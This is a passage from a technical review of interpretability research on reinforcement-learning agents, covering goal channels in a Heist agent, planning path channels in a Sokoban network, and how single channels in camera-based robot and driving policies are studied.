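The results don't amount to a simple scale with one object after another along it. The researchers could not predict which constant would select which object, and they had no firm explanation for why lowering the activations in layer 4a led to the red key. The arithmetic of convolution suggests why prediction is difficult. Leaving aside the operations between the layers, adding a constant c to all the inputs of a neuron with weights W changes its sum from Σ W·a to

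Σ W·(a + c) = Σ W·a + c · Σ W

So the sum rises if the neuron's weights add up to a positive number and falls if they add up to a negative one. The same constant pushes neurons in the next layer in different directions and by different amounts, so its effect is not a shift along a single scale from "blue key" to "gem".

The researchers also tried to steer the agent towards or away from particular objects with the vector method of Mini and colleagues, but it was far less effective than the constant. This seems to count against the researchers' account. The vector is a difference between recorded activations, so it contains the change in level that an object really causes. If that level determines the target, the vector should redirect the agent at least as well as a uniform shift that never occurs in play. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* itself warns that the constant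 may work through a different pathway from the one the network normally uses.

### Negative activations along the route

The researchers then followed the channel averages through whole games, which gave them their main explanation. In the channels that varied most, the average jumped whenever the agent collected something. In channel 18 of layer 4a, it rose from −12.6 at the start of one game to −0.8 at the end.

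In this channel's map, strongly negative regions followed the corridors to places where the agent still had to go. When the agent collected a key, the region around that key went to almost zero, which produced the change. The researchers call this spatial gating. Spatial gating would also explain part of the effect of a positive constant, because higher activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

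To test the idea, they set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze. The agent could still enter every arm, but it always went to the unedited one. When they shuffled the objects, it avoided the edited arms regardless of which objects were there. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough, and leaving out one of the 13 reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so this edit is more realistic than inserting large constants, and the researchers regard it as their strongest causal evidence. It shows that the agent relies on the activations at a place to go there. It is less clear whether the agent relies on their being negative, because setting a region to zero also deletes all other information about that arm, including that it contains a key. An agent that can't detect anything in three arms will naturally choose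 the fourth.

The summary describes the negative activations in two conflicting ways, as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing targets that the agent should leave for later. The experiment fits only the first description. If negative activations held the agent back from an arm, removing them should have made the agent more likely to go there.

### What probes can read in each layer

The researchers trained linear probes on each layer to predict the current target object and the direction the agent should move. Guessing would be right about 20 to 25% of the time.

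| Layer | Target correct | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First fully connected | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second fully connected | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Third fully connected | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The researchers see two phases here, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers convert it into a movement. Accuracy for the target falls steadily after layer 3a, which supports this fairly well. Accuracy for direction fits less well, because it is already 63.6% at layer 3a, nearly as high as at the best fully connected layer.

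In the first row, a probe on the whole of layer 1a does no better than guessing, yet the researchers found single channels in that layer that identify objects very well. Five channels detect the blue key with an accuracy above 90%, five the red key and three the gem. The probe had access to all of these channels, so either the two tests measured different things (whether a blue key is present, as opposed to whether it is the current target) or the probe missed information that was there. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks the information.

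Those thirteen channels are also exceptions to the claim that the agent has no specialised channels. Separate detectors in the first layer are not surprising, because keys and gems in Heist differ in colour, which a filter can detect directly from the pixels. Objects begin to share channels later, when the network has to combine information about the objects, the maze and the order of collection. The Maze agent, by contrast, has no obvious cheese channel in the first layer and eleven in the middle.

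### Sparse autoencoders find the same sharing

Shared channels might be polysemantic neurons. The network would then have a separate feature for each object, with each feature spread over several channels, and a sparse autoencoder might recover these features. The researchers trained five autoencoders on each of layers 3a and 4a. Each one rewrote the 32 activations at a position as a combination of 128 possible features. When the rewritten activations replaced the originals, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for layer 4a and 102% for layer 3a.

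The researchers then set single channels to a range of values at one position in a maze with four arms, and recorded which object the agent went to. They did the same with single features from the autoencoder. One channel in the original layer could send the agent to different objects depending on its value, and so could one feature. Because no feature was specific to one object, the researchers concluded that sharing is a real property of the network and not a product of overlapping features.

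The researchers point out a serious limitation of the test. Most of the values that redirected the agent were above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, so they show how the later weights can respond to extreme inputs, not what happens in ordinary play. A feature that responds only to green keys in ordinary games might still send the agent to the gem when set to ten times its usual strength.

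The near-perfect reconstruction is also ambiguous, because a good autoencoder would achieve it, but so would one with too little pressure to keep its features inactive. With 128 features for 32 channels, such an autoencoder could come close to copying the channels, and its features would then be shared between goals wherever the channels are. Showing how many features are active at a typical position, and what activates each one in ordinary frames, would help rule this out.

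### When a label fits one channel

"Cheese" works as a label for channel 55 because a person can see that the channel's map peaks where the cheese is. But cheese is the only thing to look for in Maze, so the experiments can't separate "cheese" from "yellow object" or "the thing to reach". Mini and colleagues tested whether the channel follows the cheese's position, and didn't need to test whether it responds to cheese in particular. If another reward appeared in the maze, channel 55 might well respond to that too, perhaps at a different strength. The two agents may therefore be more alike than they seem. Both may have channels that mark places to go, but only Heist also requires information about which object is there.

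When a channel encodes an object's identity in the strength of its response, the usual ways of labelling the channel give misleading answers. Suppose a channel reaches about 2 at a red key, 4 at a green key and 6 at a blue key. The image patches that activate it most will all show blue keys, and if we count only activations above 5 as high, it will also appear to respond selectively to blue keys. The label "blue key" would seem well supported, although the later layers could be using the channel to recognise all three keys. Channel 18 is even harder to label because its informative activations are the most negative ones, which a search for the strongest positive responses would miss.

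Checking frames from the channel's full range of activation, as Cammarata did for a curve detector, would catch both problems. In a game, it's even easier to swap the object at one position, keep everything else the same, and record the activation there, rather than the average over the map. A channel can be named after an object if it has one high value and three near zero, but if it has four distinct values, the researcher needs to describe the whole scale. To find out whether the agent uses the channel, the researcher still has to replace the activation for one object with the normal activation for another.

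The Heist researchers suggest that agents with several goals may represent them differently from agents with one. The comparison can't establish that, because the Heist agent also has a third as many convolutional layers and far fewer channels, and a small network is more likely to use the same channels for several purposes. Most of the Heist results come from a single saved copy of one agent, and the roles of individual channels shifted during training. Training the small network on Maze and the large one on Heist would separate the effect of the number of goals from that of network size.

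## The Sokoban agent: channels that store planned moves

The labels for the CoinRun and maze agents mostly refer to things on the screen, such as a buzzsaw or a piece of cheese. An agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban must also plan moves many steps ahead, and its network has channels for those moves. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of such an agent's hidden state by hand and labelled 75 of them. The study appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

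### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls, floor, boxes and targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right and pushes any box it walks into. It can't push two boxes at once or pull a box, so a box in a corner without a target is stuck and the level can't be solved. The levels in this study have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge. The agent earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

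The network has about 1.29 million weights. Its design, called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), comes from a 2019 study by Guez and colleagues. The input is an image with one pixel per square of the board, and each pixel's colour shows the kind of object there. An encoder of two convolutional layers processes this image and passes the result to three recurrent layers with 32 channels each. Every channel has a 10×10 map, so each activation corresponds to one square of the board.

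A recurrent layer keeps a hidden state, a set of activations that it carries over from one moment to the next. At each step of the game, the network runs through its three recurrent layers three times before it outputs a move. Each run is called a tick, and the third layer feeds back into the first. The network can therefore extend a plan over nine layers of computation per step and continue it at the next step. After the third tick, a fully connected layer converts the third layer's hidden state into action probabilities and a value estimate.

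Giving the agent extra time, by showing it the first frame for six additional steps before it moved, raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. An earlier paper on the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), reports that the agent often paces in circles at the start of a level, and that its plans change 60% faster while it does so.

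To update its hidden state, each recurrent layer applies 3×3 filters to the encoder's output, the previous layer's hidden state and its own earlier hidden state. The results form four sets of maps, the gates i, j, f and o. The new hidden state is

h = o ⊙ tanh(f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j)

where c is a second stored state, ⊙ again multiplies matching entries, and tanh squeezes a number into the range from −1 to 1. The gates i and o can be negative, so the activations in h can be negative too. Replacing c with its average at the start of every step lowered the solve rate by 21%, while doing the same to h left the agent unable to solve any level. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore concentrated on the 96 channels of h.

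### The channel groups

| Group | What the channels mark | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction | 20 (3 up, 6 down, 5 left, 6 right) |
| Agent movement | Squares that the agent will leave in one direction | 10 (3 up, 2 down, 1 left, 4 right) |
| Combined path | A mixture of two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 (one per direction) |
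| Pooled next action | The next move, across the whole map | 4 (one per direction) |
| Entity | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The box-movement, agent-movement and combined-path groups make up the 59 "path channels", which store the plan. The plan starts in the box channels. One agent-down channel, for example, copies a box-down channel but shifts it one square up, because the agent must stand above a box to push it down. The grid next-action channels then pick out the planned move at the agent's current square. The pooled next-action channels spread that move across the whole map, where the fully connected layer can read it.

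Only eight channels mark objects. This is less surprising than it would be in CoinRun, because every object in the Sokoban input has its own colour and fills exactly one pixel. The encoder's output also reaches all three recurrent layers at every tick, so the network has little need to store information that is still in the input.

### What one activation means

Suppose a box (B) has to reach a target (T) two rows down and two columns to the right. The plan is to push it down twice, then right twice. If we simplify the activations to 0 and 1, two of the channels look like this:

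| Row | Board | Box-down channel | Box-right channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B · · | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 2 | · · · | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 3 | · · T | 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 |

The 1 in the second row of the box-down channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it down. No box is there yet. Each activation stores only the move from its own square, so we find the path by following the moves from one square to the next. The target's square is zero in both channels because the box will stay there.

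After the second push, the agent is above the box and has to walk around to its left side. The agent-movement channels store this detour as "left" on one square and "down" on the next.

The network also has to delete moves once the agent has made them. After the first push, the agent stands where the box was. The weights from the encoder turn this new position into a value with the opposite sign to the planned move's, which cancels the 1 in the first row.

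Many of the real maps are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so Taufeeque and colleagues had to calculate a correction for each channel. Some channels also represent a planned move with a negative activation. For instance, channel 17 of the middle layer is strongly negative wherever the agent will push a box down. Searching for its highest activations would therefore return the wrong squares, as it would for channel 18 of the Heist agent.

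Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another down from it. At that square, the short-term "right" channel is active and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term "down" channel stores the later move. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the later move transfers to the short-term "down" channel.

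### Predicting moves up to 50 steps ahead

If these labels are correct, the channels' activations should predict what the agent does later. Taufeeque and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a channel responds more strongly at a random square where the predicted move will happen than at a random one where it won't. Guessing gives 50%. Short-term box channels scored above 95% for the next 10 steps, and the short-term and long-term channels together scored above 95% for moves up to 50 steps ahead.

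That result is less precise than it sounds, because most squares have no planned move. If the agent will push a box down from 4 of 64 squares, a threshold that catches 90% of those squares and 10% of the other 60 would mark 3.6 correct squares and 6 wrong ones on average. The AUC could still be above 95%.

The earlier probes avoid this problem because their F1 scores count false alarms as well as misses. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict box directions from the activations at a single square in all three layers, and it reached an F1 score of 86.4% on hard levels. The activations at a square therefore contain fairly accurate information about the plan, even if a single channel would produce many false alarms.

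### Changing the plan

Accurate prediction doesn't show that the agent uses these activations to choose its moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using another agent of the same design that they trained themselves. They first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction of the next push from it, or "never" if there would be none. A probe given only the 32 activations at the square did almost as well as one given the surrounding 3×3 patch. Probes given the raw board instead of the activations did far worse, so the agent must have computed most of this information itself.

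Bush and colleagues used the probes to change the agent's route. For each answer, such as "right" or "never", a probe has a list of 32 weights, and adding this list to the activations at a square pushes the network towards that answer. In specially built levels with a short and a long route, they added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent pushed the box along the long route in 56%, 73% or 81% of levels, depending on which layer they edited. Adding random vectors of similar size worked in 4% to 32% of levels. Edits meant to change the agent's own walking route worked in at least 90% of levels, compared with about 30% for random vectors.

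Researchers can make such edits without a probe if the channels are labelled. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of play and, at each step, used the labels to edit the channels to try to make the agent choose a different move. They counted an edit as successful if the agent made any of the alternative moves they tried to induce. The last two rows give the scores of the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
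|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, with a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, with a probe | 20.7% |

The next-action scores confirm those labels, but they are weak evidence about planning because the next-action channels are the last stage before the output. The box-movement score is stronger evidence because those channels can change the move only through several later stages. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the researchers included steps when it was, which would explain at least part of these channels' lower score.

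Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that editing labelled channels works better than editing with probes. The difference is large for agent moves, but the error ranges overlap for box moves (86.3 ± 2.1 and 82.5 ± 2.5). The probe scores also come from hard levels, while the channel scores apparently come from medium ones.

Both box scores also rely on a lenient definition of success. The 82.5% counts an edit as successful if at least one of three alternative directions worked and did not lead to an obvious dead end. Without that allowance, the same probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases. Some of the failures are reasonable, because the agent often would not push a box against a wall if it would later have to get the box away from there.

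A probe's direction is a weighted mixture of channels, and according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the earlier probes had combined information from the path channels. Labeling individual channels also helps explain the network's weights, because someone who knows what two channels represent can tell what the weights connecting them do.

### Why single encoder neurons have no meaning of their own

The two encoder layers come before the 96 labelled channels, and labelling their neurons would be pointless. Neither layer replaces negative values with zero or applies any other nonlinear step, and the recurrent layers apply their filters directly to the encoder's output. Ignoring constants, an image x therefore reaches a gate as

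G(B(Ax))

where A and B are the two encoder layers and G holds the gate's own weights. Now take any invertible matrix R that mixes the channels between A and B. Because BA = (BR⁻¹)(RA), an encoder with layers RA and BR⁻¹ produces the same output for every image, although each neuron in its first layer responds to something different.

For example, suppose one neuron's activation, u, marks targets, another's, v, marks the agent, and a gate computes 2u + 3v. We could replace the two neurons with p = u + v and q = u − v, and have the gate compute 2.5p − 0.5q. This equals 2u + 3v, so the network behaves as before, but the neurons no longer fit the labels "target" and "agent". The same argument applies to the encoder's output, which G receives without a nonlinear step. InceptionV1 sets each neuron's negative values to zero before the next layer, so a swap like this would generally change the result.

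The combined effect of the three layers does not depend on how the encoder splits the computation among its layers. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the three layers out into a single kernel for each gate of each channel. The receptive field formula gives the kernel's width: two 4×4 filters and a 3×3 filter, all with a stride of 1, give 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 9. Each kernel therefore has 9×9 positions and three colours. Because each kind of object has its own colour, a person can see from the kernel which objects raise or lower the gate, and at what distance.

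The kernels for box-movement channels start a plan from both the box and the target. A typical box-right kernel activates squares a little to the right of a box, where the box would go next, and squares a little to the left of a target, from which the box would reach it.

### How kernels extend a path

The 3×3 kernels between path channels then extend these short pieces. In a box-right channel, one kernel activates a square if the square to its left is active, which extends the path forwards from the box. Another activates a square if the square to its right is active, which extends the path backwards from the target. In a simplified row of six squares, with the box on the first and the target on the last, the two pieces meet after two passes:

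| Stage | Square 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the encoder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one pass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The forward kernel would also activate the target's square, because the square to the left of the target is active. The encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this with negative contributions, and similar contributions stop a path at walls.

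Other kernels allow turns by passing activation between channels for different directions, for example from a box-down channel to a box-right channel. Their weights are smaller than the straight kernels' weights, so a path usually turns only where it can't continue straight. If two directions remain possible at one square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other until only the strongest is active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two equally good routes. When they set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

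The straight-line pattern is clearest in averages over many kernels. Many of the individual kernels that connect one box-down channel to another have the ideal pattern, but most do not. The explanation therefore fits the channels as a group better than it fits any particular pair.

On boards much larger than those in training, the plan fades after 10 to 15 squares. If the extension kernels carry the plan, strengthening them should make it reach further. Multiplying all the kernels between hidden states by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares, including a 16×16 level that it had failed before. This also strengthened connections that don't extend paths, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the extension kernels.

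### How negative activations remove a dead end

The same kernels can also remove part of a path. In a 20×20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the path that starts at the target soon reaches a fork. The straight kernels are stronger, so the path continues straight until it hits a wall, then turns and ends at a second wall.

At this second wall, the box-right channel becomes strongly negative. The extension kernels spread the negative value back along the dead end, just as they spread positive values. This weakens the straight branch at the fork, so the other branch takes over and eventually joins the path that started at the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the dead end remained and the planned path went through the wall.

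Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of these activations to a value function, because it determines which branch survives. In 2024, the team had used a probe to look for a representation of each plan's value and found none. The two results are compatible, because the strength of a path is not an estimate of its reward. For example, it doesn't reflect the path's length, although the agent loses 0.1 points with every step. Short paths tend to survive because they connect to the target first. "Strength of the planned move" therefore describes these activations more accurately than "value".

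### The same channels in other networks

Labelling 96 channels by hand takes too long to repeat for many networks, so Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a program to search for path channels. They used it on four more agents with the same design but different random starting weights. For every channel, the program calculates how well the activations predict box and agent moves in each direction, allowing for shifted maps and negative signs. It assigns a label if the AUC is above 0.95. If a channel predicts moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move, the program counts it as long-term.

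| Network | Box channels | Agent channels | Long-term | Short-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 |

All five networks have both kinds of channel in similar numbers, and all have kernels that extend paths in both directions. Most also show the inhibition between competing directions. The path channels are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

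The program's individual labels are less reliable. On the original network, it found three of the four grid next-action channels and all four pooled ones, but its F1 score for box and agent channels was only 73.7%. It counted 31 box channels and 7 agent channels, while the researchers had found 20 and 10. The agent moves in the same direction as the box it pushes, so a channel for one often predicts the other, which probably explains some of the confusion. The program tests only for moves, so we don't know how many channels in the other four networks a person would have left unlabelled.

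*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) found plans in related agents that run through their layers only once per step. It used the probes of Bush and colleagues to compare networks with two and four recurrent layers. The deeper network had a more complete plan at first, but the shallower one caught up within a few steps of play, and the agents performed almost equally well. So storing future moves square by square doesn't require the original agent's three passes per step, though all of these agents are recurrent and convolutional.

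In the conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues suggest the Sokoban agent as a test case for automating interpretability research. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, ran such a test with the agent that Bush and colleagues had studied. They gave a team of AI research agents the trained network, but no access to the web or the published results, and asked whether and how the network plans. The team rediscovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 main findings in Bush and colleagues' paper. It was best at finding planned moves with probes and did not discover that the plan grows from both ends.

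The language models in this team were released in 2026, so their training data may have included the original paper. But memorization can't be the main explanation, because other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings.

### The channels without a label

Of the 21 unlabelled channels, 11 are in the first recurrent layer, eight in the second and two in the third. Taufeeque and colleagues give two descriptions of them that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, they say the channels are sometimes important and seem to help on harder levels, and so call them "heuristics", but in an appendix they describe the same channels as "not very useful". An ablation experiment was designed to answer another question, though it may appear to support the second description.

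The experiment tested where the network stores its plan between steps. The researchers ran the network on the previous frame from a blank hidden state, then copied the resulting activations into a chosen group of channels. Those channels now held only what the network could compute from a single frame in one step, while the others kept what they had built up over time.

| Channels that lost their memory | Number | Fall in solve rate |
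|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Randomly chosen path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels. Removing the memory of 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as removing the memory of the 37 non-path channels. Both groups cover all three layers, so this is good evidence that the plan is stored mostly in the path channels.

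But the 37 other channels include 16 labelled ones (eight next-action channels and eight entity channels), so the experiment can't show how much of the 10.5% is due to the unlabelled ones. The next-action channels probably contribute little, since the network recomputes the next move at every step. The entity channels are harder to judge. Ablating one that responds to targets, boxes and the agent changed the agent's behaviour in 18 of 20 levels.

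The 10.5% doesn't measure how much the agent needs these 37 channels either, because the experiment removed only their memory, and they could still compute new activations from the current frame. The next-action channels are among the 37, and editing them changed the agent's move almost every time. Removing a channel's memory can therefore do little harm even when the channel is essential, and this could also be true of the unlabelled channels. The experiment used medium-difficulty levels, and the researchers suspect that the unlabelled channels matter more on harder ones.

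The researchers also tried to predict each channel's activations, first from the visible objects and then from the objects together with the agent's future moves. The results give some idea of what the unlabelled channels contain. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over each group.

| Group | Objects only | Objects and future moves |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 0.21 | 0.66 |
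| Agent movement, including next action | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Combined path | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Entity | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| No label | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Entity channels depend mostly on visible objects. The unlabelled channels have the lowest correlation, but adding future moves raises it by about 0.25, as much as for the combined-path channels. Many unlabelled channels may therefore be less distinct versions of path channels.

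The unlabelled channels also differ greatly from one another. Channel 3 of the middle layer has a correlation of 0.68, slightly above the average for box-movement channels, while channel 27 of the first layer has only 0.09. The researchers' notes suggest, with a question mark, that channel 0 of the first layer marks some box-left moves. They counted channel 25 of the third layer as a combined-path channel, although their notes call it unclear and suggest that one of its squares tracks value or time. Another team might have divided the combined-path and unlabelled channels differently.

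None of this shows what the agent uses the unlabelled channels for. The fully connected layer takes input only from the third recurrent layer, so at least 19 of these 21 channels can affect the move only through other channels. This is consistent with the researchers' view that the unlabelled channels influence the plan but don't directly determine moves.

Some of the agent's behaviour also remains unexplained. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets when these are within 10 to 15 squares of each other, and the agent sometimes switches between boxes to save steps. A slight change to an obstacle can change the whole plan for no obvious reason. Researchers could test whether any of this behaviour depends on the 21 unlabelled channels by ablating only those channels on hard levels and, as a control, ablating 21 random path channels instead.

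## Driving and robot policies that see through a camera

Every buzzsaw in CoinRun looks the same, and the Sokoban agent receives one pixel per square. A camera on a car or robot records shadows, reflections and objects from any angle, much like the photographs InceptionV1 was trained on. Neurons in a policy that uses a camera might therefore be easier to label than a game agent's, but there is very little evidence either way. Nobody appears to have published a channel-by-channel study of a convolutional driving or robot policy, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban, or to have removed a labelled channel from one and counted the failures, as Hilton and colleagues did for CoinRun. Existing studies show where some channels respond, which parts of the image affect steering, or what neurons after the convolutional layers respond to.

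### One image point per channel

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) give the most direct view of single channels in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*. They trained a two-armed PR2 robot to hang up a coat hanger, put a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. For each task, a network received the camera image and the robot's joint positions and speeds, and output the motor torques for one arm.

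The network has three convolutional layers, without the pooling that often discards exact positions. The researchers copied the first layer's starting weights from InceptionV1, so Gabor filters in that layer would say little about what robot training produces. The third layer has 32 channels with 109×109 maps, and an operation called the spatial softmax reduces each map to a single point. It converts the activations a_c of channel c into weights that add up to 1, then uses these weights to average the positions:

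s_c(i, j) = exp(a_c(i, j)) / Σ_{i′,j′} exp(a_c(i′, j′))

f_c = (Σ_{i,j} s_c(i, j) · x_ij , Σ_{i,j} s_c(i, j) · y_ij)

Here x_ij and y_ij are the image coordinates of position (i, j). A map with a single row of five positions shows how this works:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| exp(activation) | 1 | 1 | 20.1 | 54.6 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.259 | 0.703 | 0.013 |

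The weighted average position is 3.69, close to where the activation is strongest. The later layers receive only the 32 points, or 64 numbers, from the image.

A point is meant to show where a channel responds most strongly, but it does not show whether the channel has detected anything. If the activations were 4, 0, 0, 0, 4, the point would be at position 3, where the channel does not respond. It would also be there if all five activations were zero. In a real map, all 11,881 positions receive some weight, so a single activation has to reach about 9.4 to outweigh all the others combined when they are zero. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes every feature is always visible exactly once.

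In the trained networks, the points followed the target object and the robot's gripper and arm. Several tracked distinctive parts, such as the left pole of the clothes rack or the left corners of the shape-sorting cube. In the bottle task, points lay on both sides of the bottle and on its cap, and none followed a second bottle in the background, although the network had not seen that bottle in training.

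The researchers first trained the convolutional layers only to locate the target. Training on the whole task then put more points on the relevant objects and fewer on the background. For the bottle, a policy that kept the earlier features succeeded in 55.6% of trials at the training positions, compared with 88.9% after full training. The features as a whole therefore became more useful, but these success rates don't show which points the robot relied on.

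A researcher could easily test this directly by changing the two numbers that set one point's position and watching the arm. Levine and colleagues don't report doing this. They did reduce one source of misleading labels by using cloth to cover the robot's left arm, which held the target during training. Otherwise the network could have used the arm to locate the target, much as the CoinRun agent could use the wall to locate the coin.

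*The Curious Robot* (2016) examined single neurons in a network that had learned from a robot's physical interactions with objects, such as pushing and grasping. The researchers ran the network on 2,500 ImageNet photographs of household items and showed the ones that most activated certain neurons. Some neurons in the fifth convolutional layer responded most strongly to spherical objects, cereal bowls or round biscuits. These responses make sense for a network that learns about grasping, but top images alone can suggest the wrong label, as the clocks did for InceptionV1's curve detector. *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (2023) still described the internal mechanisms of such policies as not clearly analysed. It attributed actions to inputs instead of labelling neurons.

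### PilotNet's combined map

PilotNet, a network from the chip company NVIDIA, learned to steer a car by imitating human drivers. It receives an image from a front-facing camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) showed activation maps from its first two convolutional layers, which highlighted useful features of an unpaved road but nothing useful in a picture of a forest. The network had learned to detect these road features from steering angles alone.

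To find out which parts of an image determine the steering, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, combined the maps of all five convolutional layers. They averaged the channels in each layer to get one map per layer, Ā₁ to Ā₅. Starting from the last layer, they enlarged the map to the size of the one below and multiplied the two, position by position:

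M₅ = Ā₅, and M_k = Ā_k ⊙ U(M_{k+1}) for k = 4, 3, 2, 1

where U enlarges a map. A final enlargement brings M₁ to the size of the image. An activation in the last layer depends on 61×61 pixels, so Ā₅ is blurry, and multiplying it by the earlier maps makes the result sharper.

The combined map highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and the grass beside a road, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind the researchers believed was absent from the training data.

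They tested the map by shifting parts of the image sideways. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering angle almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the rest of the image had much less effect. They had widened each highlighted region by 30 pixels, so the test can't distinguish an object's effect from that of its immediate surroundings, but it is good evidence that the map highlights the areas that matter for steering.

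The map can't provide labels for neurons, because the first step averages their activations. Suppose one channel responds to lane markings and another to parked cars. If their activations at some position are 4 and 0, the average is 2, the same as if they were 0 and 4. The calculation also leaves out the fully connected layers that turn the activations into a steering command, so a channel with no effect on steering counts as much as one that makes the car turn.

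More recent work on convolutional driving policies still relies on combined maps. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) trained a policy in the driving simulator CARLA to use its channels for different parts of the image. They applied a softmax to each channel's map, as Levine and colleagues did, and scaled it by the channel's average activation. They then kept only the largest value among the channels at each position, and training rewarded a high sum of these values. Two equally active channels contribute 2 to the sum if they focus on different positions, but only 1 if they focus on the same position.

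This raised the driving score on a set of test routes from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100. It might also have made single channels easier to label, but Mirzaie and Rosenhahn combined the channels into one heatmap instead of examining each separately. The highlighted area covered 27–33% of the area of pedestrians, vehicles and similar objects, up from 6–9%, but only 1–2% of the highlighted area lay on such objects, about the same as before. The new heatmaps seem to cover more of these objects largely because they highlight more of the image.

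### Decision trees for driving neurons

*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes single neurons in driving policies, but these neurons are in the small controller that follows the convolutional layers. The policies kept a car in its lane in VISTA, a simulator based on real driving data. The simulator supplies exact quantities for the labels, such as the heading error (the car's angle relative to the lane) and the lane offset (its distance from the centre of the lane).

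For each neuron, the researchers recorded these quantities and the neuron's activation during driving, then fitted a decision tree to predict the activation from the quantities. One path through a tree might be "the car is more than 20 cm right of the centre, and it is pointing further right", with a predicted activation of 0.8. The neuron's label is a list of such paths, each with its own activation. This suits neurons whose meaning changes with their activation level, like the shared channels in Heist. A second classifier predicts the most likely path from a neuron's activation, so it can be used when the exact quantities are unknown.

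Wang and colleagues compared six controller designs on three main measures. The first is how much a neuron's activation varies among moments on the same path. The second, the mutual information gap, is how much more the most informative neuron reveals about a given path than the second most informative one. The third, modularity, is high if each neuron is informative about only one path. The best design overall was the neural circuit policy (NCP), a sparsely connected recurrent network.

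| Driving results | NCP | Other five designs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation within a path (lower is better) | 0.0068 | 0.0124–0.0191 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.39 | 0.14–0.20 |
| Modularity | 0.977 | 0.968–0.985 |
| Inferred conditions that were true | 60% | 52–62% |
| Share of route driven without a crash | 100% | 42–100% |

The NCP's neurons have more clearly separate roles, and one of them makes finer distinctions when the car is right of the lane's centre. But when the researchers inferred conditions from the activations, about 40% of those conditions were false at that moment (fourth row), which limits what a person can learn from a neuron while the car is driving. The researchers trained five networks of each design for two simpler tasks but report no such repeats for driving.

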